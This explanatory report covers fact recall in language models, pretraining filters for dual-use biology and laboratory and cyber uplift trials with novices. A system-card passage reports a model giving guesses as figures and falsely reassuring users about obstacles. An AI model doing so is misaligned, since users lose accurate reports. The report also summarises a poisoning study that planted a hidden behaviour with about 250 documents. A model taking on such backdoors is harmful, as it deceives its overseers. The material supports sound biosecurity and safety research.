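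These questions ask for a single fact, so there is little to work out step by step. Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. With thinking, the models trained to do it became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of attempts. More varied answers could make at least one of the eight more likely to be right, but would not explain this consistency. Thinking also recovered no more than about 20% of the facts the models had not encoded, which suggests that they were not mainly inferring answers from other facts. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, often became less consistent.

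Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps a model recall facts, mainly in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's thinking with filler, the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, the filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of simple questions. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the additional computation even when the text is meaningless. But filler never fully matched real thinking, and on SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy over repeated attempts fell once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

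The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then turned thinking off and put the list in the prompt, after removing the statement that gave away the answer. The model again answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length.

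False facts in a model's own thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

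Models may also be capable of better recall than they show by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, studied models that already think before answering. They found that telling these models to think step by step helped them answer factual questions, although the models do not need this instruction for mathematics or coding. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall.

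A model's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the fact. A developer who tested GPT-5 on these questions with thinking turned off would miss more than a fifth of the WikiProfile facts that it can recall with thinking turned on.

### Giving the model the first token of the answer

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) traces many recall failures to the first token of the answer. The study tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion weights. The researchers started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Their main results leave out one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

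On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors. The share was at least 40% for all but the three weakest models, and it did not fall in larger models. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, including 4.2% of the correct answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a further test, the cue raised accuracy in all seven languages. Starting the response with a random token instead lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average.

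However, the cue gives away part of the answer, so someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

First, two Llama models reasoned in writing and had 16 attempts at each question. The 8-billion-weight model found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, and the 70-billion-weight model for 62%. So the models could often reach these answers without the cue. This is a looser test of storage than WikiProfile's, because one lucky guess in 16 attempts counts as success.

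Second, they paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and swapped the cues. In each case, the model had given the two first tokens about the same probability, and the correct one was not among its leading candidates. If the cue only supplied information, the model should be equally confident continuing from either token. Four models were more confident continuing from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored something about the answer, but the effect is modest.

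The models could rarely use what they had stored without help. When the researchers had a Llama model try 36 possible first characters and choose the best continuation, it gained little, because it was usually more confident in its original answer. The first-character cue comes from the correct answer, so only someone who already has that answer can supply it.

### Disputed facts in newer models

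Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested several models released since WikiProfile, but their test does not separate encoding from recall. Their 1,094 questions concern facts on which web pages disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. The researchers found the disagreements in web text that a standard quality filter would have removed, then checked that authoritative sources supported both versions. The models answered without access to any documents:

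| Model | Both versions | Only one version | Neither, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |

With thinking, the share of questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both versions rose by 14 percentage points. Models were also more likely to give both versions when more documents in the researchers' collection supported the less common version. This second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could not check what each model had trained on.

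A version that a model leaves out of its answer may still be stored in its weights. In two examples from smaller models, the model gave both versions when it answered without thinking, but with thinking it settled on one as the consensus and left out the other. The high share of questions answered with at least one correct version is less surprising given that each version had to have support beyond the page where the researchers found it.

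### Why Wikipedia says little about a single document

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers probably prioritize it in pretraining. Pan and colleagues add that developers often train on it repeatedly, and other websites copy and discuss its articles. Even the "rare" facts in WikiProfile come from pages that a leading model has probably seen several times, along with other texts that state some of the same facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that these facts are relatively prominent and the results may not hold for other kinds of text.

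So a model that encodes 95% of such facts would not necessarily encode 95% of the facts in a document it saw once. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with a much smaller model, a single exposure made a document's tokens only about 2% more probable on average. A fact counts as encoded only if the model produces it most of the time, and a gain that small would rarely bring a fact the model could not produce up to that level.

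## Filtering dual-use biology text out of pretraining

Filtering experiments remove text from a model's training data, often millions of documents at once, whereas most of the experiments so far added it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered versions of it for the others. Everything else was the same, so the differences in the models' scores show what the removed text had contributed.

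The filters targeted dual-use biology, which is useful in medicine and public health but could also help someone cause harm. The researchers tested models' knowledge of it with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of four-option questions written by experts. The questions cover proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous than the knowledge that builds on it, so researchers can discuss their data and results fairly openly. A model that lacks the proxy knowledge probably also lacks the more dangerous knowledge.

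### What the two filters removed

Both filters use a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 papers on the proxy topics, and the researchers kept those that were much more common in such papers than in general biology. A document with at least two of the terms counts as suspicious.

The strong filter removes every suspicious document. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, which are web pages. For the last 50 billion, which include many more scientific papers, it keeps the suspicious documents that a small classifier rates as harmless.

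| Filter | Web pages removed (first 500 billion tokens) | Documents removed (last 50 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% |

So the two filters treat about nine tenths of the training text identically, and even the weak one is aggressive.

In a test on labeled documents, the term list caught 98% of those on the proxy topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those topics. The test documents were scientific papers, machine-written rewrites of papers, and web pages that the list had already flagged. The 98% therefore doesn't account for web pages that the list misses, such as those that explain the same content in everyday words. Nobody knows how many of these missed pages remained in the training data.

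### Stricter tests give a larger effect

To find questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, such as picking the longest option, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the four options without the question. These models scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three got right and used the other 868 as a stricter multiple-choice test.

They also made a cloze version, after dropping 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view. They scored it by likelihood, with a correction for the length of each answer. Guessing would score 25% on every test in this table:

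| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing on the cloze test, but only about half of it on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Some of those questions probably still have shortcuts, because a question stayed in the set even if two of the three models guessed it correctly. A model may also be able to rule out some wrong options using general biology. On the cloze test, even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for the test to detect. The filters probably removed somewhere between half and all of the knowledge these tests can measure.

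Filtering might also have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, which would lower scores even if the model knew just as much biology. To check, the researchers filtered nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the term list and trained both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on them. Both models improved by about 2 points on the stricter test, and the gap of about 10 points between them remained.

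In one experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers on the proxy topics to contain false information, then added the results to the filtered training data. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false statements should not teach a model correct answers. The researchers suspect that the biology-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A model that trains on a leaked document could likewise make a small gain on such a test without learning any of the facts.

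Filtering reduced other knowledge only slightly. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, compared with 44.8% for the weakly filtered model and 43.2% for the strongly filtered one. After 10,000 steps of further training on related papers, about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model's original level on the proxy questions.

### Filtered models can still read

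To compare stored knowledge with supplied text, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts of papers on the proxy topics. An expert would know the answers, but a non-expert would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered each question once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt.

In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues write that the filtered model scored nearly at chance without the abstract but close to the unfiltered model when given it. They suggest a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine stored knowledge with what it reads.

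The filter had kept facts out of the model's weights, but the model could still find an answer in a paragraph it was given. It learns to do that from text on every subject, so filtering out one part of biology hardly affects the ability. The experiments with invented celebrities showed the same difference between using facts stored in the weights and using facts supplied in the context.

Someone who already has a hazardous document can paste it into the prompt, and the model can then work from the exact words whether or not it trained on them. Training on the document therefore matters mainly for users who don't have it and can't easily find it. They depend on whatever the model stored, which is probably very little after one exposure. The open-book test was easy because the answers were in a short abstract, so it does not show that a filtered model could explain a long technical document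 as well as an unfiltered one, or notice what the document leaves out.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking could limit the use of supplied text. This method trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes text on the unwanted subject. They also see a possible benefit in the filtered model's ability to use text it is given. A developer that keeps its model's weights private could filter the training data for everyone and give only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

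### Why 33.7% to 30.8% is a 33% reduction

Anthropic published a filtering experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a small fine-tuned language model to score every document and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

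On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on the harmless tests did not drop significantly. The post calls this a 33% reduction, although the difference is only 2.9 percentage points. The calculation first subtracts the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

share of the advantage that remains = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, so filtering removed 33% of it.

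Subtracting chance makes sense. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among four options, a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of the answers, and a score of 30.8% means it knows about 8%, a reduction of a third. But the calculation magnifies small errors when both scores are close to chance. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

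By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of the advantage on the full set of biology questions. This does not show that their filter was better, because the models, training data and range of subjects all differed. Both figures also come from questions with shortcuts, which may hide part of the effect.

Chen and colleagues had trouble judging filters in advance. Of the classifiers they tried, a large model with written instructions did best on labeled test documents. But when they used it to double-check the documents the small model had flagged, filtering no longer lowered the WMDP score but raised it slightly. They suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real pretraining text. A filter's accuracy on a convenient test set may therefore be a poor guide to what it misses in practice.

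### Filtering tokens and measuring the effect in compute

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, but a document filter must keep or remove the whole document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a method that filters individual tokens instead. A classifier labels the tokens, and the unwanted ones either give the model no training signal or are replaced with a placeholder. The experiments used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few for useful tests of dangerous capabilities.

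The main results are in units of computing power. The researchers measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to match it on medical text

For the largest model, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and replacing the unwanted tokens with placeholders caused one of more than 7,000 times. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. If model size and training data shrink by the same factor, that unfiltered model would have roughly 20 million weights instead of 1.8 billion.

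The 7,000-fold figure is based on predicting medical articles and does not mean that misuse becomes 7,000 times harder. A large difference in compute can correspond to a much smaller difference in what a model can do. Other tests also showed an effect, however. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and with token filtering they gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions.

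The slowdown grew with model size because filtered models improved more slowly than unfiltered ones, so filtering became more effective relative to no filtering. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller filtered models did. A very large filtered model could therefore have a large slowdown and still know more medicine than a small one.

To test how much labeling errors matter, the researchers also randomly reversed some decisions of their best classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. Even a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. A developer with a poor classifier could compensate by removing more text, though the model would also lose some other knowledge. But random reversals leave a great deal of medical text scattered across the training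 set and also remove harmless text, so the results don't show what happens when a nearly perfect filter misses a few pages.

### Do a few missed documents matter?

The experiments on memorization and recall suggest that a single page the filter misses matters little, because the model sees its content only once and in only one wording.

The results of O'Brien and colleagues fit this view. Their filters almost certainly missed some relevant text, yet scores on the cloze test fell to about chance. They also tried all four combinations of strict and lenient filtering in the two stages of training. Lenient filtering lets more relevant documents through, but on each of the two stricter tests, scores for the four combinations were within 3 points of each other. They speculate that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small part of the training data. Filtering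 out toxic language, which doesn't depend on particular facts, has been less successful.

The opposite concern is that models that learn efficiently may need only a few examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions this possibility and cites four earlier works:

- *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered toxic language at several levels of strictness. Its subject is a style found throughout the web, so it is weak evidence about rare technical facts.
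- *Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove those that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories had labels, filtering worked less well than the paper's own method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to a few parts of the network and then deletes them.
- Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, argue that labeling a whole pretraining set is impractical. They propose suppressing unwanted knowledge in a finished model and then training a new model to imitate it. Their main experiments do not vary the number of missed documents.
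- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, state the concern most directly and test how filtering weakens as it misses more text.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left different shares of the Spanish stories in the training data, as if a filter had missed them. Even a small share made the model noticeably better at predicting Spanish. But 1% of the Spanish text is about 7 million tokens, or many thousands of stories, which repeat the same common words and grammar in many combinations. Such repetition is ideal for learning a language, but a model doesn't get it for a fact that appears on a single page.

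Their own method, like the one in *Gradient Routing*, trains a small part of the network on text labeled as unwanted, then deletes that part. Unlabeled Spanish text mostly affected the same part. After the deletion, a model trained on data that included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. The method could therefore offer some protection against documents that a filter misses, although the models tested were tiny.

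Shilov and colleagues cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) to support their claim that the problem gets worse with scale. This study planted malicious documents in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If a filter misses a fixed share of documents, more will get through in a larger training set, so a constant threshold would be easier to reach.

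However, the study used 250 planted documents, all designed to teach a single hidden behavior. A model has to learn much more to answer varied questions about a technical subject. Still, the study and the experiments by Bordt and colleagues on contaminated test questions both undermine the idea that a larger training set always cancels the effect of a fixed number of documents.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns a single page and the other a small share of a very large collection. The 1% that a filter misses can include many documents on the same subject, which together have the repetition and variety that one page lacks. The filter's errors are also unlikely to be random. If it misses a page because the page uses unfamiliar terms, it will probably miss other pages that use the same terms. The number of missed documents then matters less than whether they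 cover the same facts.

### Newer studies leave the question open

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) says it is unclear whether larger models that learn from fewer examples will need more extensive filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* says the benefit of filtering might grow with model size, then decline once models can learn a dangerous capability from the few samples that the filter misses. Its results show no such decline, but they only cover models up to 1.8 billion weights.

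*DETER* (November 2026) combines filtering with extra training steps that make a model worse at predicting the removed text. It notes that documents the filter misses can still end up in ordinary training. The experiments again use medicine as the unwanted subject, in models with up to about a billion weights. The paper cautions that the trends may not extend to hazardous capabilities or larger models.

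*No Safe Dose* (2026) varies the share of unsafe pictures in the training data of image generators. The models produced more unsafe images as that share rose, but 13% to 23% of their outputs were unsafe even when the data contained no known unsafe pictures. Missed pictures could not explain this, since three other classifiers unanimously flagged as unsafe only 0.1% of the supposedly safe pictures. The models had presumably combined harmless elements into unsafe images. Images are a loose comparison for technical knowledge, but the result suggests that a capability remaining after filtering need not come from missed documents.

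The studies that vary or plant unwanted material all use far more than one document:

| Study | Unwanted material in the training data | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Routing* | Unlabeled stories from a fifth of the data | Prediction of similar stories |
| Shilov and colleagues | Different shares of the Spanish text, where 1% is about 7 million tokens | Prediction of Spanish |
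| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Medical text missed through random labeling errors | Prediction of medical text |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | About 250 planted documents | A planted behavior |
| *No Safe Dose* | Different shares of unsafe pictures | Unsafe images |

None of the filtering studies isolates the effect of a single leaked document. The study by O'Brien and colleagues is the closest in subject, but it compares models whose training sets differ by millions of documents. Experiments that do isolate a single exposure, such as those by Chang and colleagues and by Banaei and colleagues, inserted harmless text into ordinary training data. Researchers could add one proxy document back to a filtered training set and compare the resulting model with one trained identically but without that document. They would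 probably need many such documents and repeated runs, because each document's effect would be small.

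## From correct answers to laboratory work

The filtering experiments tested how well models answered biology questions, most of which covered proxy knowledge. In the Tarrow example, such a test would end once the model named the slipped belt, but the owner would still have to get the slicer working. Laboratory work also depends on the person doing it, so researchers measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and without it.

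### 153 novices in a laboratory

The central trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

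The participants worked on five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The models came from three developers and included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so the classifiers cannot explain the results.

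The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. Almost everyone had expected higher numbers:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
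| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.)

The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result suggests that the forecast of 27% was far too high, but it is weak evidence that models made no difference.

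The models may have helped on easier measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. This difference was significant, but it was one of several comparisons. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

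After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling makes the estimate more precise by assuming that results on one task are informative about the others. For the core tasks, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the pooled model gave an estimate of 1.32.

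The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. (Active Site, which ran the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*) The steps of a task come in sequence, and anyone who reaches a late one has usually passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the models seem to have helped people get started and get further, though they did not measurably help them finish.

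Earlier laboratory trials were too small to show much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. One had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten, and its results tended to favour the group with AI.

### The same models did very well on written tests

Before the trial, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the trial, novices with access to o3 for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than those without it.

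People with models also do much better when the task is on paper or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices used several leading models to work through eight sets of biology problems. They outscored internet-only novices on seven sets, and experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. Overall, they were about four times as accurate as the internet-only novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial and concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

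UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in 2025, describes a similar gain in written planning. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with a group that used only the internet. (Odds are not the same as probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54%, not 94%.)

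A good plan helps only if the person can carry it out, and the laboratory trial offers some evidence about what hindered participants. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without models grew more confident that models would have helped.

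Written tests also do not measure how well a person can ask a model for help. Experts write most of the questions in biology benchmarks, using the right terms and including the details that matter, which a novice may not know to do. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner would struggle to describe. However, neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success in the cell culture task.

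UK AISI reports the opposite from its own laboratory studies, in which novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It has published few details. That correlation might also arise because motivated people both ask more questions and work harder, or because people who get further have more to ask about.

Some of the models' advice was wrong. On a task that involved analyzing genetic sequences, they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The people with models requested materials sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

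Researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial's result may therefore understate what a novice could do with a current model, though better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work.

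### What developers tested in 2026

Users still need to be able to judge the answers newer models give. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to plan a biological or chemical attack with the model's help. The model gave figures that turned out to be guesses, made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while others carried them into their plans.

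The same model scored 0.58 on a written virology test with images, while experts averaged 0.22. Yet the biology experts who worked with it gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Anthropic's science fellows also tried the planning exercise. They needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers, and reviewers rated the resulting plans as only marginally feasible.

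A defensive exercise gave a more favorable result. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them experts on plant diseases, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. So a model can stand in for much specialist knowledge when the user already has scientific training and help using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices. The teams in the crop exercise only had to write a plan, though, not make it work.

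Anthropic is less certain about misuse than the card's summary suggests. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background produce a known weapon. In the main text, it calls this difficult to establish with full confidence and, as a precaution, treats the model as having the ability. It also plans to drop an automated design test, partly because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a living system.

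Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the new Beam model or Kimi K3. The plans written with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared Beam with another model rather than with the internet, it addresses Beam's marginal risk but does not show how much either model helps. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not cover practical skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

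### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A baker may know from the feel of dough that it needs more water, without being able to write down a rule. If dangerous laboratory work depends heavily on such knowledge, a model that has learned every published text on the subject would still be of limited help. Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters in this work.

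Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, considers it a major barrier. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she used past programs, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, to argue that gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee success. A more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the argument to AI and describes two Soviet weapons in more detail. A Russian institute designed both and sent extensive protocols and samples to other facilities, but the staff there could not produce either weapon without the designers' help on site. One took five years to produce, partly because the facility had to adapt the process to its own equipment and conditions.

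In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, tacit knowledge includes much more than tricks that an expert forgot to write down. People may not be aware of some of the things they do that make an experiment succeed, and others learn these only by working beside them. Teams develop knowledge that no single member has. An organization's working habits can help or hinder learning, and secrecy tends to hinder it. Even correct instructions from a model are still written information, and a user without the relevant skills cannot tell whether they are correct.

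Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that developing biological weapons requires skills that are hard to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and they examine past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses. From these cases they identify what makes a technical project succeed and argue that language models can put it into words. They also report that three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave them accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

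The evidence on each side has gaps. The Norwegian case shows that a determined individual can succeed at demanding practical work, but it is a single case from chemistry, and Brent and McKelvey chose it because the person succeeded. Their conversations with models test the quality of the instructions, not whether a beginner could follow them. The Soviet cases do involve people trying to follow instructions, but those people worked in large organizations decades ago and could not ask a model for help when something went wrong.

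The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to both. They had expected cell culture to be difficult for novices, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded anyway, so at least some skills that look tacit can be learned from videos, text and repeated attempts. The finding that models often gave wrong advice also favors Brent and McKelvey, because better models could remove that cause of failure. But the novices often failed to notice the wrong advice, which is the problem Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

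Repeating the trial with current models would help distinguish between the two views. Completion rates should rise considerably if wrong advice was the main obstacle, and much less if it was a lack of practical skill.

Even a large rise would not settle the dispute, because the trial left out much of what a real project requires. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and treated the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards joining the parts of a project as one of the hardest problems. The people surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected laboratory results to translate only partly into real-world risk. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful, a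 human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### Computer security, where a model can test its own work

A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again within seconds, without needing a person to do the work or judge the result. Laboratory feedback can take days and is often hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI notes that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, whereas many older tests use images that scientists selected for publication.

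Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) illustrates how much this kind of checking helps. The research institute combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw in software. Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Companies reported far more flaws after they got access to it, but they were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms, partly because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. Biology has no equally quick way to confirm that a suggestion works.

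OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, a risk category the company defines itself.

A model's skill at security tasks does not automatically make the person using it better at them. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a series of security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Refusals partly explain these results,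 since the models turned down at least one request from half of the people with AI.

As in the laboratory, novices gained the most at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave the novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than a general boost at every stage.

Novices who worked on biology problems by computer showed the same gap between a model and its user. They did far better with models than without, but the models often did better still on their own. A user can discard a correct answer or steer the model towards a worse one. When a task is entirely digital, the user can avoid this loss by leaving the whole task to the model. In a laboratory, a person or a machine still has to do the physical work, and the model has only the information it is given about what happened.

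### Whole models, not single documents

None of these trials varied the models' training data, so no part of the 13.5-point difference in the cell culture task can be credited to a particular training document. The task compared participants who had access to several models, each trained on an enormous amount of text, with participants who had no access to them. Some of the difference may come from the models' knowledge of basic biology, some from their ability to explain things patiently, and some from web pages or notes that participants supplied in context.

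Measuring what a single document adds in such a trial would take two groups of novices, one using a model trained with the document and one using a model trained without it. This is impractical because so few novices complete the tasks. If 6.6% of one group finished the core tasks, the trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A single document would presumably have a far smaller effect, so detecting it would take a far larger trial.
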